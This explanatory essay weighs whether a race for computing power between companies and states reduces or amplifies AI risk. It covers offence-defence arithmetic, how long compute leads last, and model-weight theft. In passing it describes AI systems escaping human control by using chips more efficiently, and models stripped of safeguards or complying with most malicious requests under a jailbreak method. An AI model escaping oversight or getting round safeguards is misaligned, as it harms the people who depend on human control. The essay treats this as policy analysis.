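# Whether racing for superior computing power reduces or amplifies AI risk

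## What does it mean to out-compute every threat, and who proposes it?

Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that AI models run on. The largest technology companies buy as much of it as they can get, mostly to make money, but some people in the industry also argue that having more of it than anyone else is a way to keep people safe. AI could help criminals and hostile governments do great harm, and AI systems might one day do harm on their own. These people argue that the rest of the world will stay safe as long as its defenders always have more compute than the threat does. A race for compute would then protect people, provided the right side wins, but if the argument is wrong, the race may cause some of the disasters its supporters hope to prevent.

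Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, stated the argument plainly in July 2024. Meta had just released a new series of its Llama language models with open weights, so anyone could download them and run them on their own machines. Critics feared that criminals would do so too. Zuckerberg replied in an open letter, reported by TIME, that as long as everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more compute "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he wrote that those who protect society against the misuse of AI "must always have a greater balance of power and resources". His 2024 prediction about what large institutions would be able to do had become a requirement that somebody has to make sure is met.

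Zuckerberg compares this to ordinary policing. People in a free society own tools that can do harm, but the police and the army have more weapons and better intelligence. He expects defenders to run the same AI models as everyone else on many more chips, and so to get more thinking out of them. He expects them to have better models too in some cases.

### What compute is for

AI companies use compute in three ways. They train models, which means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well on a vast amount of data. They run the finished models, which is called inference. Every answer takes processing, and usage is usually measured in tokens, the chunks of text a model reads or writes. They also do research, testing ideas for better models, though most of the ideas fail. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, bases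 much of its argument on research. More compute allows more experiments, which reveal more ways to get a better model out of the same chips.

People who want defenders to have more compute don't always want it for the same use. Zuckerberg's argument about criminals is mainly about inference. In his argument, both sides have the same model, but the defender wins because it can run a hundred copies to find security flaws in a hospital's software while the attacker can run only one. Anthropic's argument about China is about training and research, where extra compute produces a better model sooner. So a lead in compute (the ratio of one side's computing power to the other's) might help in one of these ways but not the other.

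A company could also have far more compute than all criminals combined and use none of it for defence. In the essay, Zuckerberg describes personal agents that plan recipes and monitor people's sleep, and tools for starting a business. Meta plans to use most of its compute for individual goals like these. He does propose that the leading AI companies commit "significant technical resources" to helping the government secure critical infrastructure, but he gives no figure.

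### Three kinds of threat

The argument seems to fit criminals and terrorists best. A ransomware gang may rent some servers or steal time on somebody else's, but large companies and governments can outspend it many times over. They already have this lead, so nobody needs to win a race to get it. It is uncertain, though, whether the lead protects the gang's actual victims. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told TIME that AI-powered cyberattacks are a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and few resources, "far away from Silicon Valley". He also pointed out that not every large actor is benevolent. The side with more compute may be an authoritarian government whose own citizens need defence against it.

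For biological weapons, Zuckerberg relies much less on compute. He wants governments to control the physical production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster. He also says that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, that these compounds have rarely become a significant problem, and that society should adjust its strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. Waiting for such cases is risky because the first one could be very large.

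A rival state is much harder to outspend because it has its own data centres, engineers and budget, and can respond to what the other side builds by building more. Any lead over it is narrower, and how long that lead lasts depends partly on what the rival does. Zuckerberg wants an American lead over China and supports the export controls that keep advanced chips from Chinese laboratories. He calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" and warns that a policy that delays American models by a month could endanger it.

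Another possible threat is AI itself, either a system that escapes human control or a laboratory whose AI improves itself so quickly that nobody else can check it. Zuckerberg concedes that such a system might use chips so much more efficiently that it could outmatch everyone else with a fraction of the world's compute. He proposes that companies build enough computing capacity to keep the large majority of it under people's direction, but if an AI had that advantage, the number of chips on each side may no longer show which is stronger.

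Zuckerberg treats all three as questions of "balance of power", but he uses the phrase for both parity and superiority. He describes parity in a thought experiment where a single person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but a world in which everyone had such a lawyer would be fairer than today's. The rule that defenders must always have more requires superiority, as does American leadership over China. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026), that centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks that others discuss. But his rule requires somebody to hold superior force, and the more of it they hold, the more centralized power becomes. His answer is that many companies, governments and individuals would share this force and keep one another honest. That could work against a gang of thieves,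 whom nearly everyone wants to stop, but it is less clear that it works between two governments that each regard themselves as the defender.

The three versions can therefore succeed or fail separately. A computing lead large enough to counter fraudsters may alarm a nuclear-armed rival and still be useless against a machine that has found a better algorithm. The following sections examine each version in turn.

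### The case for staying ahead of rival states

Anthropic's *2028* is the fullest recent statement of the case for out-computing a rival state. It describes two versions of 2028, the year by which the company expects AI systems powerful enough to transform the economy and society. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models, and its best systems are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and the Chinese state has put them to use faster. Anthropic wants the American government to act now to secure the longer lead.

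Authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for large numbers of people to watch, inform on and arrest others, and Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove that limit. It points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities already combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications. The company also expects a government that controls a newly capable model to put it to military use within weeks. Its example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built a similar model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone could fix the vulnerabilities.

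Anthropic also argues that a lead is good for safety. When two sides are level, it says, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. On this view, a long lead would let American companies take care and give China more reason to negotiate. To show what is at stake, Anthropic cites a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

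These numbers are good evidence that Chinese models were easier to misuse, but the argument depends on a lead making the leader careful, and they are much weaker evidence of that. American companies also compete with one another, so a two-year lead over DeepSeek would not relieve the pressure that OpenAI, Google and Meta put on Anthropic.

A well-known forerunner of Anthropic's reasoning is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked on the OpenAI team charged with keeping superhuman AI under control. The chapter on rival states, *The Free World Must Prevail*, starts from the claim that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Aschenbrenner compares the effect to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but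 the American-led coalition had weapons some 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

He also emphasized safety, arguing that a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, for instance by stopping for six months in the middle of the most dangerous period to make sure its systems were under control. A country only two months ahead could not stop for that long. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

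Aschenbrenner thought the American advantage lay in algorithms rather than chips. He thought China could make good enough chips and build power stations faster than the United States, and he expected it to steal the algorithms unless the laboratories greatly improved their security. Anthropic, writing two years later, when it could look back on the record of export controls, puts compute first. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

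Anthropic has since treated staying ahead and going fast as separate goals. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thinks a coordinated slowdown could give companies a year or two for safety work without the United States losing its lead. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he repeated that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the United States should maintain its export controls. He also denied that his company's strategy had ever meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Zuckerberg instead said in September that each company should see to the safety of its own technology, as ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg distances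 Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Both men support an American lead, but they now disagree about whether keeping it requires racing.

### Who stands to gain

Nearly everyone who makes these arguments would profit if governments accepted them. Meta is spending heavily on data centres and wants permission to build them faster. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, counts Meta among five companies that own two-thirds of the world's compute. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, says the other four alone hold more than 70%, with Meta trying to catch up. The two figures conflict, but by either one, a handful of firms would supply the defenders' advantage. Goodman objects that Zuckerberg promises superintelligence for all but ignores the power that comes from owning the machines it runs on.

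Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips in question, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, found this view close to Zuckerberg's. Anthropic has a different interest, because a slowdown that preserves the companies' current ranking benefits the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. According to Lawfare, Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

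Commercial self-interest may be clearest in Anthropic's and Meta's positions on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, since each position fits the company's business. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which competitors can copy in this way, and it calls distillation by Chinese laboratories industrial espionage. Meta publishes open models, and Zuckerberg defends the freedom to "learn from anything you can observe".

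This is a reason to look hard at what the proponents assert without evidence, above all that having more compute means being safer, but it doesn't make their arguments false. Companies are not the only ones making these arguments. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says many American policymakers and think tanks treat the contest with China as zero-sum.

### Two ideas from the study of war

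Whether more compute brings safety depends first on the offence-defence balance, which is the amount of resources an attacker needs to overcome a given amount of defence. If a thief with £20 bolt cutters can get through a £60 bicycle lock, each pound spent on attack defeats three pounds spent on defence, and a cyclist who only matches the thief's budget will lose the bicycle. The same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose that one unit of compute used for attack can overcome *k* units used for defence. A defender with *D* units is then safe from an attacker with *A* units only if *D*/*A* is greater than *k*. A tenfold lead is therefore plenty when *k* is 3, but far too small when *k* is 1,000.

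Zuckerberg's rule that defenders should have "more" compute therefore leaves out the most important detail, how much more they need. The amount surely differs between hacking and biological weapons, and it may change as both sides spend. Compute also can't provide everything defenders need. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI told TIME in 2024 that offence "needs only to get lucky once" while defence must succeed every time, and that a virus can kill in days while deploying a treatment can take years. With more compute, defenders might design the treatment in an afternoon, but people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it.

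The second idea is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind and everyone may end up worse off. Something similar happens when a parent buys a heavy car to protect the children in a crash. The heavy car makes a crash more dangerous for people in small cars, so the neighbours buy heavy cars too. Nobody meant any harm, but everyone has spent more, and the first family has lost most of the protection it paid for.

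The security dilemma is acute for data centres because the same chips can look for software flaws to repair or to exploit, and an outsider can't easily tell which. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Aschenbrenner had already partly answered this, though he doesn't use the term security dilemma. He expected the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", since a country about to fall permanently behind would have only a short time to disable its rival's data centres. This is a problem for his own proposal to seek a decisive lead, because a more decisive lead would give the other side a stronger reason to attack before it is established.

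### What "reduces risk" has to mean

A race for compute reduces risk if it leads to fewer or smaller catastrophes than would occur without it. These catastrophes could come from misuse (including a government's use of AI against its own people), from war, or from loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways nobody can stop or reverse. The risks have to be added together, each weighted by its likelihood and harm, because a race can reduce one and increase another. Suppose that racing cut the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from 2% to 1% but raised the chance of an equally destructive war from 1% to 3%. The race would halve the risk of the cyberattack but increase the total expected harm.

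The answer also depends on what "without the race" means, which the proponents could make clearer. Anthropic compares a long American lead with a near tie, and Zuckerberg compares superintelligence for everyone with superintelligence for a few. Aschenbrenner does consider an agreement between the two countries, but dismisses it as unstable because either side could break out and win within months. Not racing might mean that the United States stops while China continues, which Amodei and Bauschard both reject. It might also mean that both countries slow down, or that the United States keeps its advantage in chips but runs its research below full speed. Racing could easily be safer than stopping alone but more dangerous than either of the other two options.

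## How does a lead in computing power become a lead in ability, and how long does it last?

Meta, Anthropic and Aschenbrenner all expect the side with more chips to have better AI, more of it, or both. They are broadly right, but a large lead in compute produces a much smaller lead in ability, which disappears unless the leader keeps renewing it. By recent estimates, the United States has roughly seven to nine times as much AI compute as China, yet its best models are less than a year ahead.

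### From chips to ability

Training, running models and research each turn compute into ability in a different way. In training, a model's performance rises predictably with compute, but each further gain takes more compute than the last. A company also needs a great many chips on a single project to reach the frontier at all. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the Washington think tank CSIS compares this threshold to nuclear deterrence, where a country needs enough weapons rather than as many as its rival. CSIS judged that China had enough chips to match a leading American training run of about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. But it expected that, on current trends, a single frontier model would need millions of chips by 2030.

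When compute is used to run models, the advantage it gives is closer to proportional. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* treats AI systems as "virtual employees". A country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many of them, even if both countries' models are equally good. Chip counts are only a rough guide to how many a country can run, because running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. In a result listed in *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

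In research, more compute lets a lab test more ideas at once and, increasingly, employ more AI systems as researchers. Many of the discoveries are ways to get the same performance from less compute. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new training method halves the compute a model needs, a lab that adopts it doubles its effective compute without buying more chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how fast this efficiency improves, ranging from about three to four times a year. At that rate, a lab whose algorithms are a year out of date would need three to four times as many chips to keep up. An AI system might also be dangerous with very little hardware, as Zuckerberg conceded. If it had 1% of the defenders' chips but used them 200 times as efficiently, it would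 have twice their effective compute.

Anthropic thinks a lab with few chips can't catch up by finding better algorithms, because finding them itself takes a lot of compute. It calls algorithmic improvements "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that if both sides can use the same improvement, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. The Chinese company DeepSeek has developed several widely admired methods, but they narrow the gap only if they help DeepSeek more than they help its richer competitors.

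### How much research speed a lead buys

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at about 9 to 1. But a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research something like 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the compute lead because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and because the tenth-best idea is usually worth less than the best.

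One pair of numbers can't establish a general law. But suppose that research speed rises as some fixed power of compute:

speed ratio = (compute ratio)^*a*

Since 3.5^*a* = 1.9, the exponent *a* is ln 1.9 / ln 3.5, or about 0.51. Speed therefore rises roughly as the square root of compute, so a lab needs about four times the compute to go twice as fast. If the United States and China each pooled all their compute in one project, the American project would have nine times the compute and run about three times as fast.

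The United States has no national project that pools its companies' chips. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others each have their own, and they duplicate much of one another's work. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explains why a fivefold national advantage might therefore leave China only three to six months behind. When it was written, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the group's scenario, China holds 15% of the world's compute and gathers two-thirds of that into one national effort, which would then have 10% of the world total, as much as the top of OpenAI's range. A government that can order its companies to share chips may therefore erase much of a rival's lead without acquiring more chips.

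Parrack's estimate implies a larger gap than the actual one, which has stayed under a year. If two labs started level and one worked 1.9 times as fast, the slower lab would need almost 11 more months after the first year to reach the same point, and the gap would grow by about as much every year after that. A lead in computing power may have sped up progress less in the past, when AI did less of the research, and Parrack expects the effect to strengthen as models improve. Chinese labs may also get part of their progress from American ones.

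The advantage in the number of working copies is much larger. If both countries had equally good models, Parrack says, the United States could still deploy about nine times as many AI workers, enough to set several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. He regards nine as roughly a minimum. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China spent half a unit on research and one American lab matched it, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other work and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17. If four American labs each spent half a unit, the ratio would still be 14. The bigger uncertainty is what the extra copies would do, since most would be writing software and answering customers rather than working on defense.

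Companies already have to choose among these uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of the disclosures it recommends for AI companies, in which a company uses 64% of its compute for research into new capabilities, 19% for serving customers and 4% for screening for misuse. The figures are illustrative, but they show how little of a large stock of compute might go to protection.

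### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of the compute lead vary with the date and what the researchers count. In May 2025 the research organisation RAND estimated in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* that the United States had 77% of total compute capacity and China had 12%, or a little over 6 to 1. In November 2026 Dan Wang put the ratio at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a few weeks after Parrack put it at 9 to 1. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the ratio would be about 11 to 1 if Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to chips.

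The ratio may well grow, because China makes so few advanced chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. China's plentiful electricity and fast construction don't make up for its weaker chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) calculates from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The paper projects that the Chinese data centre will stay far behind until at least 2028.

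All these figures describe who owns the chips or where they are located, which is not always the same as who benefits. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. For example, a customer in Brazil who runs a Chinese model on an American cloud adds to both America's compute total and China's influence.

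The lead in models is harder to measure, and the estimates disagree more. Wang put it at six to nine months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the top Chinese models "several months or more" behind. But researchers at Stanford University concluded in 2026 that China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead", according to AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*. Part of the disagreement may come from the benchmarks, which can't show which country's models are better once both score close to full marks. Most recent estimates put the gap between three months and a year, well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes to secure.

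Even that gap may matter less than how widely each country uses the AI it has. Anthropic warns that China could more than make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and security services. RAND is more optimistic about the United States, arguing that total compute lets a country deploy AI broadly and support many competing labs.

### Why the leader stays ahead while everyone catches up

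Rivals usually reach any given ability soon after the leader, but by then the leader has usually moved on. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how both things happen at once. In their model, the performance *p* of an AI system depends on the money *i* that its developer spends on training compute:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

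Here *f*ₕ gives the number of calculations that the money buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance that those calculations produce. Better chips improve *f*ₕ, and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. For example, training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders can reach higher levels. Pilz and colleagues imagine a dangerous ability that only the largest developer can reach at first. Later a medium-sized company can train a model that has it, and eventually so can an individual, but by then the largest developer has a much better model. Its advantage grows if it also increases its spending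 faster than the others, as the leading companies have done.

This makes Zuckerberg's argument about criminals more precise. The large developer discovers a dangerous ability first, which gives defenders time to prepare before attackers get it too. Defenders could use the better model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models become able to exploit them.

### How long is the window?

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) offers a way to estimate how long a lead lasts. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. On average, that cost fell 47% every three months, or about 13-fold a year. Some costs fell much faster. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later,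 a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

Suppose that a leader can only just afford some ability today, and that a follower has a budget *R* times smaller. If the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, the follower has to wait *T* years, where

*g*^*T* = *R*, so *T* = ln *R* / ln *g*

With *g* = 13, a follower with a ninth of the leader's budget waits ln 9 / ln 13 = 0.86 years, or about 10 months. A follower with a thousandth of the budget waits about 2.7 years. The second budget is more than a hundred times smaller, but the wait is only about three times longer because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's budget to the follower's. To double a 10-month lead by outspending the follower, the leader would have to raise that ratio from 9 to 81.

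How long a lead lasts depends on how fast the cost of a given ability falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that it falls about five- to tenfold a year, with about threefold coming from better algorithms alone. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached ability falls much faster at first, by 75-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in cost | Wait with a ninth of the budget | Wait with a thousandth of the budget |
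|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (algorithms alone) | 24 months | 6.3 years |
| 5-fold | 16 months | 4.3 years |
| 13-fold | 10 months | 2.7 years |
| 75-fold | 6 months | 1.6 years |

Roodman and Bye found that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If it slows steadily over those two years and then holds, the follower with a ninth of the budget waits only about 7 months, while the one with a thousandth still waits about 2.7 years. A state with a large budget would therefore catch up sooner than the simple calculation implies. However, part of the early fall in price may come from companies charging a premium for new abilities until competitors arrive, and a state that runs its own models wouldn't pay that premium.

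The example makes some other large assumptions. It treats money and compute as interchangeable, although export controls can make a chip more expensive in China than in the United States, or impossible to buy. It assumes that the follower keeps the same budget and spends the same share of it on the ability in question. It also treats a benchmark score as a fair measure of what an attacker can do, but a model might answer chemistry questions well and still be little help in a laboratory.

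Most importantly, Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models, so the calculation assumes that somebody has already trained a suitable one and will let the follower use it. A follower that has to train its own model also needs training compute, but the amount required may fall just as fast. The LessWrong analysis *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* found that the training compute needed to match an older model fell 16-fold a year by the median estimate and nearly 60-fold by the mean. The estimates vary widely because outsiders know little about the compute used to train many models. At 16-fold a year, the two waits would be about 9 months and 2.5 years, close to those in the original example.

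### When the window doesn't help

A head start helps defenders only if they know it has begun. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss some of a model's dangerous abilities in testing and learn of them only after the public, including criminals, has the model. In that case, attackers and defenders start at the same time, however much compute the developer has.

Some dangerous abilities may never need a large model. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Pilz and colleagues think that similar tools could play a crucial part in developing biological weapons. A small group might be able to train such a tool as early as a large company could, in which case the company's lead in compute would provide no warning.

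Better models also stop helping once they reach a task's performance ceiling, where further improvement makes no practical difference. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a modern system has almost no advantage over an old one at this task. The same could happen with some attacks. Once a model can write a scam email that fools most people, a criminal has little use for a better one, and cheap models eventually reach that level too. Defenders would still be able to run more copies, which Pilz and colleagues think could remain a substantial advantage.

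In other fields, attack may be so much easier than defence that even a better model isn't enough to protect against misuse. A very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments may have to restrict the spread of abilities like this from the start, since they can't count on defenders using the extra time to find a defence.

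Somebody also has to do the defensive work. Companies may have little commercial reason to protect a rural water utility, so governments might have to pay them. An AI that guards a network may need access to sensitive systems and permission to act without waiting for human approval, and one that detects manipulation might have to read private messages. Lawyers and officials could easily take the whole of a 10-month window to decide what to allow.

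The window is shortest against a rival state, which can train models close to the frontier. It may be useless against loss of control, because a model that its developers can't control is a poor tool for defence. If a careful developer finds that a new kind of model is uncontrollable and refuses to release it, falling costs will eventually let someone less careful build the same kind of model. The leader would need to use the time it had gained to solve the control problem or to stop others from building such a model.

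### How a lead leaks away

Followers can pay for their own progress, wait for prices to fall, or take shortcuts. One shortcut is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, which still takes chips but lets a lab skip many of the failed experiments that the leader had to run. Anthropic cites distillation, talent and loopholes in export controls as reasons Chinese labs have stayed close with so much less compute.

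*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes three things that kept Chinese companies near the frontier: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models. In November 2026, the American government and AI labs moved to block all three at once. Parekh suggests that the American lead, previously three to six months, could grow to nine. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also reports a possible gap of up to nine months. If the lead grows that much, it will be good evidence that China's earlier progress depended heavily on American chips and models. Even then, the United States would be only nine months ahead despite a ninefold advantage in compute.

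Distillation also makes the follower's speed depend on the leader's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would too, because they would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Likewise, when a leader with poor security speeds up, some of the extra progress should go to its rival.

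A rival can catch up faster by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the finished model without the months of training and years of research behind it, and can also remove its safeguards. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that the leading labs are not on course to withstand a determined state. He wants research to slow down partly to give the labs time to improve their security.

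Developers can also give the weights away, as Meta does with its open models. Pilz and colleagues stress that this is irreversible, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. A person with one such chip has far less than a thousandth of a large company's compute, so the worked example would predict a wait of well over 2.7 years. The actual wait is shorter largely because someone else has paid for the training and one person needs only one copy of the model.

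None of these leaks gives the follower more chips. A state that steals an American model but has a ninth of the compute can run about a ninth as many copies of it, and a criminal with a downloaded model can run far fewer. The defender's remaining advantage is that it can run more copies, and a nine-to-one lead will be enough only if one attacking copy can't match nine defending copies.

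## When both sides spend more, does the attacker or the defender gain?

The result of a contest depends on how much the two sides spend in total as well as on the ratio between them, so a nine-to-one lead in compute doesn't decide it alone. In simple models of invasion and hacking, when both sides spend more, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. In software, though, the defender gains later only if it can fix flaws about as well as it can find them.

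Total spending matters because a race for compute rarely strengthens only the attacker or only the defender. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many of the AI abilities that help attackers break into computers can also strengthen defences, so cheaper and better models tend to increase both attack and defence.

### Why the ratio isn't enough

The bicycle-lock calculation used a fixed number *k* for the units of defence that one unit of attack can overcome. Some strategists define the offence-defence balance as a similar ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defences, they put the balance at 3 to 1, which implies that $6 million would beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio need not stay the same as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half of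 a border is of little use, because the attacker can walk round it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as hard to overcome.

France's Maginot Line had such a gap along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost of fortifying it, and the German plan of 1940 depended on going around the line. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

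They describe a contest by a function *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. The number *k* then depends on how much the defender has invested:

*k*(*D*) = *D* / (the smallest *A* that gives the attacker a chosen level of success)

If *k* rises as *D* grows, more spending makes attack relatively easier, and if *k* falls, more spending favours defence. Another way to measure this is to hold the ratio of *A* to *D* constant and see whether the attacker does better or worse as both increase.

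### Armies and missiles

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, an attacker tries to break through a front with *N* points. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly and has *D*/*N* at each point. The attacker masses its troops at a few points, up to a limit of *M* at each, beyond which soldiers and vehicles get in one another's way. Defending is easier than advancing, so the attacker needs *B* times the defender's strength at a point to break through. At each point where the attacker masses as many troops as it can, the number that get through is

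*M* − *B* × *D*/*N*

or zero if that is negative. Garfinkel and Dafoe draw their charts for ten points, a required ratio of 2 to 1 and a limit of one unit per point. With those values, an attacker with one unit of troops against a defender with one unit can make a single full-strength assault, which gets 0.8 units through. If both have three units, the attacker can make three assaults and get 1.2 units through in total. If both have five, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker still can't mass more than one.

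The Normandy landings of 1944 worked in a similar way. Allied deception led Germany to spread its troops among many possible landing sites. The Allies were already suffering from congestion on Sword Beach, so they might have gained little by sending more men there at once. Germany could have guarded every site it thought plausible if both sides had had far larger forces, but if both forces had been far smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything.

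Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever the attacker can exploit gaps at low levels of spending and the defender can eventually close them all. Each point must also be safe once the defender fully covers it, and an attack that fails at every point must fail overall. Missile defence probably doesn't qualify, since a ship's interceptors would get in one another's way if it tried to block every possible path. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target. Ten missiles against ten interceptors would let one missile through on average, and 100 against 100 would let ten through, so the attacker gains at every level as both sides spend more.

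### A system with 100 flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so most of the attacker's discoveries remain usable. As both search more, the defender finds more of the flaws the attacker has found, and eventually almost all of them.

An invented example, adapted from their model, makes it possible to test a compute lead. Suppose that a system has 100 flaws, and that a search effort of *A* finds each one with probability 1 − *e*^(−*A*). An effort of 0.1 finds about 10% of the flaws, 0.69 finds half and 3 finds 95%. If the defender repairs everything it finds, the attacker can use only what the defender has missed:

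usable flaws = 100 × (1 − *e*^(−*A*)) × *e*^(−*D*)

When both sides put in an effort of 0.1, the attacker has about 9 usable flaws. As both efforts rise equally, that number peaks at 25 when each is 0.69, then falls to about 5 when each is 3. If the attacker stays at 0.1 and the defender puts in nine times as much, 0.9, the attacker has about 4.

Four flaws may still be too many, since one critical flaw can be enough for an attacker to cause damage, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The defender's lead has more than halved the number of usable flaws, but an attacker with four on average still has at least one about 98% of the time. The remaining flaws matter less if the attacker needs several that work together, or if most of them don't give access to anything important.

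Now suppose that the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them.

| Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if it repairs half in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 25 | 37 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | 27 | 0 | 48 |

Equal efforts of 3 now leave about 50 usable flaws instead of 5. If the defender searches nine times as hard as the attacker, 48 remain, because it already knew about almost all of them and is limited by how many it repairs in time. Repairing 90% of the flaws it knows about in time, instead of half, would cut the number from 50 to 14 with no extra searching.

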